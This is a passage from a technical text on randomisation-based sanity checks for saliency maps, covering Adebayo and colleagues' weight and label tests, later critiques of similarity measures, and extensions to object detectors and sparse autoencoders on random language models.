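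The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Farsang and Grosu later used on VisualBackProp's masks, compares two pictures window by window for brightness, contrast and pattern. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide. The fourth measure, histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, records the directions in which the values change within each cell, and correlates the records of the two maps. It therefore compares the positions and directions of edges. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only on the ImageNet maps, because both suit natural images better than digits on a plain background.

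To check that a high value is meaningful, they compared real maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with pure noise. For the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. This result is reassuring, but the check is not demanding, because no saliency method produces pure noise. Comparing the maps of two different photographs would have been more informative, because those maps are unrelated but share the method's general look. The results for Grad-CAM suggest that this baseline may be well above zero.

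### What happened to each method

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and Grad-CAM pass the checks, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail. They give no simple verdict on gradient times input and integrated gradients, because visual inspection and the quantitative measures give different results. The table gives the results as they describe them.

| Method | Weights re-initialised in a cascade | Labels shuffled |
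|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, but similarity stays high on SSIM | Map becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the map still covers most of the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | Not discussed |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients | Outline remains, signs are lost | Outline remains, signs change |

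The best-supported finding is that guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same on every architecture and data set, whether the researchers re-initialised the whole network or any single layer. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses the maps of a bird from the Inception v3 experiment. It describes the guided backpropagation maps as noisier towards the end but with clear edges throughout. It counts SmoothGrad as passing, but observes that when the network becomes random, the SmoothGrad map resembles the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. So even a map that passes may get part of its appearance from the photograph.

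Adebayo and colleagues' finding that guided Grad-CAM maps do not change is harder to accept. The method multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so the product should change when Grad-CAM changes, most obviously where the Grad-CAM factor falls to zero. In the published NIPS reviews of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a reviewer of the submitted draft noticed that the guided Grad-CAM maps looked pixel-for-pixel identical to the guided backpropagation maps. In one example, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a weight of zero, but the corner was not blank in the product. The reviewer thought the maps were incorrect. The published paper repeats the finding without explaining how Grad-CAM could change without changing the product, so its result for guided Grad-CAM adds little to the one for guided backpropagation.

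Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the measure. On SSIM for Inception v3, its curve lies at the top of the graph with those of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that fail. A researcher using only SSIM would have had to give all three methods the same verdict.

The likely reason, which Adebayo and colleagues do not discuss, is that Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and its final ReLU sets large areas to zero. Suppose the maps before and after randomisation are each blank except for a blob covering a tenth of the image, and the two blobs do not overlap. Then 80% of the image is blank in both maps. The windows there match and score 1, so the average is about 0.8, even though the maps highlight different places. On this reading, SSIM is misleading and Grad-CAM deserves its pass. The comparison with noise could not have revealed the problem, because noise has no blank areas.

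The choice of measure also matters for integrated gradients and gradient times input. When the signs count, their rank correlations on Inception v3 drop to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random, and their curves coincide with that of the plain gradient, so all three methods pass equally well. When only the absolute values count, the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients stay similar to the originals, as they do on SSIM and HOG. The right measure depends on how people will view the map. Many heat maps show only absolute values, so viewers can't see that the signs are now random.

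The workshop paper drew a broader conclusion than the full paper from a narrower experiment. It used only rank correlation, on 200 test images per data set. Its abstract claims in general terms that random and trained networks produce similar maps, although the plain gradient changed more than the other methods in its experiment. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, responded in *A Note about* (2018), and the full paper addressed their concerns and limited the claim to particular methods.

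### Why the outline survives

In the Inception v3 experiment, the shape of a junco, a small songbird, remains visible in the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients after many blocks have been randomised. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a row of ten pixels has eight black ones, with a value of 0. Gradient times input gives each black pixel a score of 0, whatever the gradient is. Let the other two pixels score 1 and 3 in the trained network. The table shows how the rank correlation changes when a random network reverses the order of those two scores and perhaps their signs.

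| Scores of the two non-black pixels | Correlation of absolute values | Correlation with signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (trained network) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| −3 and −1 | 0.975 | −0.975 |
| 3 and −1 | 0.975 | −0.111 |
| −3 and 1 | 0.975 | 0.111 |

The eight zeros share the ranks 1 to 8, so each receives the average, 4.5. The other two pixels receive 9 and 10. The mean rank is 5.5, so the zeros lie 1 below it and the others 3.5 and 4.5 above it. The squared distances add up to 8 + 12.25 + 20.25 = 40.5. After the swap, the products of the old and new distances add up to 8 + 2 × 3.5 × 4.5 = 39.5, so the rank correlation is 39.5/40.5 ≈ 0.975.

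The only information the absolute scores contained from the trained network was the order of the two non-black pixels. The random network reversed that order, yet the correlation barely changed. It stays high because the maps agree about the eight black pixels, as they would for any network. When the scores keep their signs, the correlations in the four random cases average exactly zero.

The effect is about as strong in a larger image. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If a fifth of them are not black, and the absolute scores of those pixels in the two networks are unrelated, the rank correlation will still average about 0.98, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

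Photographs have few pixels at exactly zero, but the input can still dominate the product. If one pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and another 0.1, and each is multiplied by its own random number between 0 and 1, the dim pixel has the larger product only about once in 18 attempts. In a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same photograph by two different sets of random numbers, which stood in for the gradients of two networks. The products resembled each other even when the random numbers differed drastically. They conclude that methods that multiply the input by the gradient may mostly return the input when the gradient looks noisy, as it tends to do.

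Integrated gradients behaves in much the same way, because with a black baseline it multiplies an averaged gradient by the image. LRP is also close to gradient times input in many networks, as the first section explained. In line with this, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a bird that remains visible in LRP maps after several blocks of the network VGG-16 have been randomised, and a digit 3 that remains visible in a gradient times input map of a network fitted to randomised data.

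One of the NIPS reviewers thought the real problem was the special role these methods give to zero. In MNIST this makes some sense, because zero means no pen stroke. In a photograph, black is a colour like any other, and a method that cannot give a black pixel any importance is questionable with or without a randomisation test. The reviewer regarded the surviving outline as a side effect of how the methods treat zero.

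That seems right for MNIST. Relative to a black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing in either the trained or the random network, so the blank background in both maps is correct. The mistake is to take a neat digit in the map as a sign that the network has learned to recognise digits. The high correlation is therefore strong evidence against judging integrated gradients maps by their outlines, but only weak evidence against the method as a calculation.

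The comparison also ignores the size of the scores, because Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this hides a property of integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in the model's output between a baseline and the input. If randomisation reduced that sum from 10 to 0.1, the rescaled map might still look the same. Seeing the numbers beside the map would alert a user to the drop.

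### Training on shuffled labels

Because nobody would use a network with random weights, Adebayo and colleagues also tested networks that had been trained but had not learned the task. They shuffled the labels of the training images, so that one picture of a 0 might be labelled 7 and another 2, and trained the network until its predictions matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. Since the labels were now unrelated to the images, the network could only memorise them one by one. On new images it did no better than guessing, or about 10% correct with ten classes.

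Adebayo and colleagues then drew maps for the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels. If the maps are alike, they cannot depend on the relationship between images and labels. They compare this to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanation of a scan stayed the same, it evidently did not explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

The maps of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and those of Grad-CAM broke up into more separate patches. In the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signs changed but the digit's shape remained. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a 0 as positive evidence. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) stresses that many of these maps look sensible even though the network can only guess. It adds that for some methods the numerical measures did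 distinguish the maps from the originals, although they looked very similar.

The label test gives weaker evidence against guided backpropagation than the weight test does. Adebayo and colleagues write in their abstract that some methods are independent of the model and of the process that generated the data. But they also report that the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly after training on shuffled labels, so the maps were not independent of the labels. The maps still looked plausible, which is a serious fault in a tool for detecting bad models.

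An unchanged map is also harder to interpret here, as the NIPS reviewer who criticised the special role of zero pointed out. A network that memorises a picture of a 0 has to use the pen stroke, because the picture contains nothing else. The same features may help it to memorise the image and to classify it, in which case a faithful map would mark the stroke for both networks. The test would be more convincing with photographs in which both the object and the background are detailed, since a network could then memorise an image by its background. Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, where the background is empty. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of tasks had confounded some of the conclusions.

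### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a saliency map that doesn't depend on the network may be showing edges in the image. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training data and has no model of what a bird or a dog is, yet for three photographs its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. The most similar maps came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also changed least in the weight test.

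Adebayo et al. also reduced a photograph to its edges and computed saliency maps for the result. For guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, these maps looked much like those for the complete photograph. The paper interprets some saliency methods as a kind of image processing that happens to run through a network, and derives why edges appear in the gradient of a one-layer network.

The comparison explains why such maps are so convincing. The edges in a photograph of a bird include the bird's outline, eye and beak, which a person would name when asked how to recognise it. Viewers who see these features highlighted may conclude that the network used them, when they have only found what they were already looking for. Adebayo and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias. An edge detector also marks twigs and the border of a fence, but viewers can easily overlook these or dismiss them as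 noise.

However, a faithful map may well resemble the output of an edge detector, because CNNs do process edges, as two of the NIPS reviewers objected. PilotNet, for example, steers by lane markings, which are edges, so a correct map of its steering would look rather like an edge drawing of the road. One reviewer also found the resemblance incomplete, because the maps included many parts of the bird that were not edges, and another suggested measuring the correlation between edges and maps. The published version gives SSIM and HOG values for the comparison.

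The evidence against guided backpropagation is that its maps look like edges and keep showing the same edges when the network is randomised. The resemblance alone would not be enough, because the network might really have been using the edges. But it probably explains why the maps stay the same after randomisation, and the comparison with edges is also a useful baseline for other studies, such as the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues.

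### What the weight test would do to VisualBackProp

Adebayo and colleagues did not test VisualBackProp, and no randomisation test of it seems to have been published. But its algorithm is simple enough that we can deduce part of the result of such a test from how Bojarski and colleagues define the mask, though they did not report this finding themselves.

NetSVF, one of the steering networks in the VisualBackProp paper, has ten convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so its first three phases re-initialise the fully connected layers. VisualBackProp does not use these layers to compute its mask, so after three phases the steering command is arbitrary but the mask is unchanged. SSIM, the HOG similarity and both versions of the rank correlation are therefore all 1. Guided backpropagation's maps, by contrast, become noisier over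 the course of the test.

This is a failure if the mask is supposed to explain the steering command, because an engineer could not use it to find a fault in the layers that turn features into steering. If the mask is only supposed to show where the convolutional layers are active, and hence which parts of the road scene reach the steering layers strongly, this is not a failure. A deconvnet picture of a unit in layer 4 also stays the same when the layers above it are randomised, as it should, because it depicts that unit, not the class score.

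The deduction is compatible with the experiment in which Bojarski and colleagues shifted the highlighted regions sideways and the steering followed. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites that result as confirming that the regions are relevant. It is good evidence that PilotNet's trained steering layers use the highlighted regions, but the evidence comes from the shifting, which ran the whole network, and not from the mask. If an engineer randomised the steering layers, the mask would highlight the same regions, and only another shifting experiment could show whether the car still steered by them.

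The fourth phase re-initialises the deepest convolutional layer, and from then on the mask can change, though it is not obvious by how much. NetSVF's deepest averaged map is a single row, so this phase changes only how strongly the mask weights the left, centre and right of the image. The nine other averaged maps, which supply all the fine detail, still come from the trained network.

Even a completely random network might produce a mask that looks reasonable, because of the averaging. Let p be the list of values in the patch that a filter covers, and let the filter's weights be random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The weighted sum is then positive for about half of all filters. After the ReLU, the average over a large number of filters is

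σ‖p‖ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 σ‖p‖

where ‖p‖ is the length of p, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The random weights have dropped out, apart from their overall size. What remains is a measure of how strong the signal in the patch is. For a 3 × 3 patch of dark asphalt with a brightness of 0.2, ‖p‖ is 0.6, and for a patch of white paint with a brightness of 0.8 it is 2.4. The averaged map of an untrained layer would therefore be about four times as bright on the lane marking as on the road, although the layer has never learned what a lane marking is.

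In a real network such as NetSVF, the first layer has only 32 filters, so the average is approximate. NetSVF also applies batch normalisation before each convolution, including the first, so the response to a patch depends roughly on how far its brightness is from the average rather than on the brightness itself. White paint on a grey road would still stand out, but so would a dark shadow. The trained network's masks marked the lines only between the shadows, which suggests that training contributes to the masks.

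The masks changed during training, which is also evidence that VisualBackProp would not fail the randomisation test completely, but the earliest mask comes after 0.1 epochs, when the network had already seen about 19,000 images. A proper test would re-initialise the convolutional layers one after another, draw masks for a few hundred of the 20,000 test images, and compare them with the trained network's masks and with the output of an edge detector. This would take little computing time because VisualBackProp is fast.

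The blind spot matters when people use the masks to monitor a car. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network trained to predict PilotNet's steering error from VisualBackProp masks. This network can learn which kinds of road scene tend to cause errors. It cannot detect a fault that arises in the fully connected layers, for instance after an update to those layers alone, because its input masks would be the same as before.

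## Repeating and revising the randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues based their conclusions on particular networks and images and four measures of similarity. Later studies used different networks, images and measures, and some of their conclusions differed. The main critics accept that a map cannot explain a network if it does not depend on that network. They dispute whether the tests reliably identify such maps, and whether a map is better because it changes more under randomisation.

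### Signs and blank pixels

Sundararajan and Taly wrote *A Note about* in reply to the workshop paper's broad claim that trained and random networks produce similar maps. They attributed this result to the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and, for integrated gradients, counted pixels that score zero simply because they match the baseline.

In the earlier ten-pixel example, the eight black pixels kept the rank correlation at 0.975. Removing them leaves only the two pixels whose order the random network reversed, so the correlation becomes −1. Over many random networks, the order would be reversed about half the time and the correlation would average zero. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites the note as showing that integrated gradients passes the cascading test when the signs are taken into account.

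This answers the objection to the calculation, but not to a heat map that shows only absolute values, where the viewer still sees the same digit. The test therefore evaluates a method together with the way its scores are displayed.

### Images with more than one object

An accurate saliency map of an MNIST digit may mark the pen strokes for both the trained and the random network, since the image contains nothing else. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that such a result is not evidence for or against the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone in the centre of the photograph.

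They describe the problem as confounding, because the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher uses for the test. Their revised measure averages the change in the map over several tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ Pr(t | x) · (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′))

Here S is the saliency map for image x, Mₜ is the network trained on task t, and M′ is the random network. In one experiment, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of the digit in half the images and trained a network to identify the incomplete ones. For complete digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps differed clearly from the random network's, although the difference is close to zero for a network trained to read digits.

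If both tasks are equally likely initially, a complete digit is twice as likely to come from the ordinary task, so the weights in the formula are 2/3 and 1/3. With no change on the ordinary task and a change of d on the other, Λ is d/3, which is not zero, so guided backpropagation passes.

"Confounding" is a misleading name for this, because Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks on the same image, so the choice of images could not create a false difference between the maps. The formula relaxes the standard. A method passes if its map changes on any one of the tasks, even if it stays the same on the task the user cares about.

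The experiments with several objects are more convincing. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. They trained one network to identify what had been added and a second to read the digit, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and the map for the network with random weights differed from both.

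They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs into single images. Each pair had one photograph from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from another five that included baboons, in random order. The correct label was always the class from the espresso group. After further training on these pairs, a ResNet-18 classifier was right about 77% of the time. For an image of an espresso and a baboon, its guided backpropagation map was positive only on the espresso. The maps for a random network and for the same classifier before the extra training were positive on both halves.

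This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld show only example maps, without similarity scores, so it is unclear how consistently the method does this. Their result is also compatible with the original one. A map may show roughly which of two objects the network used, while the fine lines within that object still come from the photograph. A user could then learn that the network used the espresso, but not whether it relied on the cup's handle or the surface of the coffee.

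Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to separate methods once researchers choose the tasks carefully, since both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) re-initialised all the weights of a small network trained on synthetic images, and every saliency method it compared also passed.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on both image and text classifiers. Binder and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the same saliency method can perform very differently when the model and the task change. Results for text should differ from those for images because much of the similarity between image maps comes from multiplying by the input, which preserves the outline of an object. A text classifier receives each word as a list of learned numbers, which has no such outline.

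### How noise lowers the similarity score

Binder and colleagues began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three CNNs. In an occlusion test, they took the 30 regions ranked highest in a map, replaced them one after another with blurred patches, and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the weight randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than those three.

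Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found a similar advantage for guided backpropagation when pixels are removed. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and measured the fall in the class score of VGG16, an older image classifier. On their scale, where higher is better, guided backpropagation scored 2.30, integrated gradients 1.85 and a random order 1.59. The comparison is somewhat biased towards guided backpropagation, because they chose its best layer using a separate set of images but used integrated gradients in its standard form.

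Binder and colleagues attribute part of the contradiction to the way SSIM treats noise. When two windows have the same average brightness, and leaving out a small constant, their SSIM is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two windows and σ_AB is their covariance, which measures how far they vary together. Suppose both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. The SSIM is then 1.6/2 = 0.8. Now add independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map. The covariance is still 0.8, but each variance rises to 4, so the SSIM falls to 1.6/8 = 0.2. The method now looks far more sensitive to the network's weights, although the only thing that has changed is the noise.

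Binder and colleagues prove a general version of this. As long as the two maps do not tend to vary in opposite directions, the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when they are uncorrelated, as maps of pure noise are. The gradients of deep ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, which may partly explain the plain gradient's good result in the weight test.

The occlusion test also has biases. Song and colleagues found that blurring maps usually improved their scores in two other tests that remove pixels. Binder and colleagues' test ranks whole regions by their average score, so it may also favour smooth maps, and they acknowledge that occlusion is not a perfect criterion. Several of them had helped to invent LRP, and Sundararajan and Taly had helped to invent integrated gradients, so both groups had a stake in the outcome. This is no reason to dismiss either argument,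 and anyone can check the arithmetic of SSIM.

### What the network keeps when its top layers are random

The cascade starts at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues write the partly random network as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ contains the trained lower layers and g the random upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, then no choice of g can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation, and this agreement raises the similarity between the maps.

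Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards with five different sets of random weights and drew LRP maps. The surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed unimportant with every set of weights. The outlines of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible, sometimes with the opposite sign. The lake and the grass were already unimportant when they explained the activity of layer 12 without any of the layers above.

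They also show that strongly active regions tend to dominate what the random layers compute. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives two equally large groups of activations, and every activation in one group is five times as strong as those in the other. When the strong group contributes a positive amount, the weak group contributes at least as much in only about 6% of random draws, compared with 25% if the groups were equally strong. A map based on these contributions will therefore usually highlight the same regions after the weights above them have changed.

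The theorem covers a single unit, but a group's total contribution also depends on its size. If the weak group contains 25 times as many activations as the strong one, the figure returns to 25%. The total contribution of a large, dim background can then be substantial relative to that of a small, bright object, though each part of the background still contributes little.

Another argument concerns skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, a classifier with many such connections. For three photographs, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP maps also hardly changed, which is the correct result if the network's output is still similar. Binder and colleagues separated the part of the map that came through the random weights from the part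 that came through the skip connection. The first part had changed a lot, but the second was larger and had stayed the same.

These arguments explain why a good map may stay fairly similar partway through the cascade, but not why it would look the same after the randomisation has reached the first layer, as guided backpropagation's did for Adebayo and colleagues. By then φ has also lost everything it learned, and the two networks share only the photograph and the architecture. Skip connections cannot explain that result either, because Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, which has none.

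Binder and colleagues also object that nobody would deploy a random network, so it is unclear what practical property the test measures. But a control can be useful even if it has no practical application of its own. For example, a laboratory measures a blank sample to learn what its instrument reads when there is nothing to detect.

Their main recommendation is sound: researchers should use the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass. They suggest restricting the comparison to pixels that the lower layers respond to, or leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, but admit that these refinements are hard to define for every architecture. The preprint's abstract warns against treating the test as the "sole criterion" for choosing a method, which the published version, Binder and colleagues (2023), changes to "primary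 criterion".

### Two attempts at a repair

Two of Binder's co-authors, Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, then helped to revise the test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues presented a smooth version and an efficient version in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and reported that the changes made the test more reliable. They proposed both versions again in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024).

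The smooth version is meant to reduce the influence of noise. The experimenter adds a little random noise to each of several copies of the image, then averages the resulting maps before judging how much randomisation changes them. In the SSIM example above, averaging 30 maps with independent noise would reduce the noise variance from 3 to 0.1. The SSIM would rise from 0.2 to 1.6/2.2 ≈ 0.73, close to the 0.8 for the maps without noise.

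Averaging has a drawback, which is that it changes the maps being tested. Averaging a gradient map over noisy copies of the input essentially produces a SmoothGrad map, so the test result may not apply to the single, speckled gradient map that a user sees. Users also have to cope with noise from the network's own gradient, because it is part of the method's output.

The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the map has become more complex, instead of comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. A random network should produce a less orderly map than a trained one. One way to measure complexity is entropy, which is low when most pixels have nearly the same score and high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. If three quarters of the pixels fall into one range of scores and a quarter into another, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If they are spread equally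 over four ranges, it is 2 bits.

This solves the problem that Binder and colleagues found with noise. A program that draws new noise each time no longer passes, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation. An edge detector also fails, because its output doesn't change.

But a method that works can also fail the efficient version of the test. Suppose a map consists of one smooth blob, as Grad-CAM's often do, and randomisation moves the blob from the dog to the fence. The map has changed completely, but its complexity is the same. A method that doesn't work can also pass, since its map may become more complex after randomisation even if it marked the wrong pixels in the trained network. It also isn't obvious that a faithful map of a trained network must be simple, because the network may rely on many scattered details.

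### How researchers use the test now

The weight test is now a standard part of evaluating saliency methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the tests of fidelity and notes that researchers randomise all the weights at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from either end of the network. The label test is extremely time-consuming, according to *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), because a network takes a long time to memorise shuffled labels and needs specially chosen training settings to do so.

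Many users re-initialise only the last layer and then compare methods by how far their maps change. *LightX3ECG* (2022) did this with a network that classifies heart recordings. Across 100 recordings, its own version of Grad-CAM had rank correlations of 0.10 and 0.11 on two data sets, against 0.16 and 0.18 for SHAP, a widely used method that measures each input's effect in combination with others. Both methods passed, but the paper also points out that its own scored lower. Binder and colleagues advise against this kind of comparison, and such a small difference could easily come from noise in the maps.

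*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) also changed only the last layer. It reports a correlation of 0.18 for its new method and contrasts this with 0.30 for both the gradient and integrated gradients. But SHAP scored 0.11 and another competitor 0.17, so the new method would have come third if lower scores were better.

Zimmermann and Loho are more careful in principle, since they cite Binder and colleagues' criticisms and describe the weight test as only a complementary check. In a January 2026 paper, they rewrite a network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights, and derive new saliency methods from them called SplitCAM, SplitGrad and SplitLRP. They re-initialised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared the maps on 566 photographs. The table gives some of their results, and lower values mean the map changed more.

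| Method | HOG similarity | Rank correlation with signs | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| Plain gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient times input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| SplitCAM and SplitGrad (12 versions) | 0.677 to 0.804 | 0.096 to 0.729 | 0.091 to 0.319 |
| SplitLRP (4 versions) | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |

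Zimmermann and Loho write that SplitCAM and SplitGrad changed substantially more than all the other methods they considered, particularly on rank correlation and SSIM. Their table supports this only for SSIM. On rank correlation, gradient times input scored lower than all twelve versions, and on HOG similarity, the plain gradient and integrated gradients did too. Almost any of these methods could rank ahead of the others if they were compared on a single measure.

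The first row is the most important for the deconvnet. When Zimmermann and Loho used deconvolution to explain a class score, randomising the layers that compute the score left the order of the pixels almost exactly the same. Only SSIM showed a clear change. A deconvolution map therefore reveals very little about why VGG16 chose one class over another.

This does not discredit Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of individual feature maps, which do not depend on the layers above those maps. Testing those pictures would require randomising the convolutional layers that the signal passes through on its way back to the pixels.

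*Disentangling Visual Transformers* ran the full cascade on HiT, a vision transformer designed so that each image patch contributes separately to the class score. The correlation between the maps fell below 0.5 as soon as the final linear classifier was randomised, then levelled off. The early fall makes sense because HiT applies that classifier to each patch to draw its map.

The levelling off is harder to interpret. The remaining similarity may come from the photograph, or it may be the ordinary level of agreement between any two HiT maps. Comparing maps of unrelated photographs would help distinguish these explanations, but the published check doesn't include that baseline.

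In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended both tests to networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. They combined three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. They inspected how the maps changed for 15 photographs and gave each combination a total score out of 7, based on six visual criteria. One criterion was whether the random network's map still looked like the output of an edge detector.

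All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of integrated gradients scored 5 and the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend more on the detector than on the saliency method, and that EfficientDet-D0, the newest of the three detectors, is the most interpretable.

The conclusion about interpretability is too strong. As Padmanabhan and colleagues explain, guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. On that detector, they were in effect testing the plain gradient. The detector's high score came from never applying guided backpropagation's ReLU rule, so it is not evidence about the detector's interpretability.

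The paper is also inconsistent about what passed. Its discussion says all the methods pass the weight test, while its conclusion says only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. But Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test only on SSD, using sonar images of marine debris to save training time, so they have no label test results for EfficientDet-D0.

Their most useful finding is that SSIM can miss a change in a map that has a repeated pattern. On Faster R-CNN, the guided backpropagation maps of the random network showed a checkerboard pattern. The centre of the pattern moved across the image, but SSIM stayed high because the squares looked alike. Noise can cause the opposite error, making a map appear to depend on the weights when it doesn't.

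### Random networks as a control for language models

Researchers have also used random networks to check methods for interpreting language models. One popular method is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large list. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, much as Zeiler and Fergus labelled each feature map from the nine photographs that activated it most strongly. Often another language model writes the labels, and an automated test scores how well each label predicts when the feature is active.

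In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features received about the same automated interpretability scores as those from trained models, and common measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar.

A likely reason is that text is highly structured before any model processes it. Even a random network passes on some information about which word it has received, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on one particular word. That feature is easy to label and will score highly. The structure comes from the input, as it does when a digit remains visible in a saliency map after randomisation.

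The features of trained models may still be meaningful. The score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity, so features for one word and for an abstract subject can score equally well. A trained model may have many features of the abstract kind even if its average score is no higher. To find out, researchers need to compare what the features represent, or change a feature's activity and see whether the trained model's output changes as the label predicts.

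In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that several interpretability methods, including saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to an experiment in which scientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard statistical analysis without the proper corrections found apparent brain activity. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with some uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

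### What a pass or a failure justifies

A method fails most seriously when its map, as people will view it, stays nearly the same after every layer has been randomised. On images with a single object, the user then cannot tell what the trained network contributed to the map. Before rejecting the method altogether, an experimenter should also test it on images with two objects, only one of which determines the label, because guided backpropagation passed the test on such images. If the map still doesn't change, the method can't be defended by arguing that the trained and randomised networks were both right to mark the same object.

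A failure partway through the cascade supports a weaker conclusion, because the lower layers are still intact and may account for the similarity. As with VisualBackProp's masks, the failure counts against the map only if the map is supposed to explain the layers that have already been randomised.

Passing a randomisation test is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be correct, as *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also notes. The result applies only to the network tested. An engineer who switches from EfficientDet-D0 to a detector with ReLUs would have to test guided backpropagation again, because the method would perform a different calculation on the new network.

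## Mathematical explanations of why some maps ignore the network

Randomisation tests can show that a map hardly depends on a network's later layers, but not why. To find the reason, several researchers have analysed the backward pass mathematically and proved results about simplified networks. The more closely a trained classifier resembles these networks, the more the results explain about its maps.

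### The same signal under three rules

The gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation differ only at the ReLUs. The table shows their rules applied to four units, which cover every combination of signs.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Backward signal | 5 | 4 | −2 | −3 |
| Gradient passes on | 5 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes on | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
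| Guided backpropagation passes on | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second class might depend on these units in exactly the opposite way, with backward signals of −5, −4, 2 and 3. The gradient passes on −5, 0, 2 and 0, which is its first result with the signs reversed. The deconvnet passes on 0, 0, 2 and 3, and guided backpropagation passes on 0, 0, 2 and 0. Both of these methods lose the −5, the strongest evidence against the second class.

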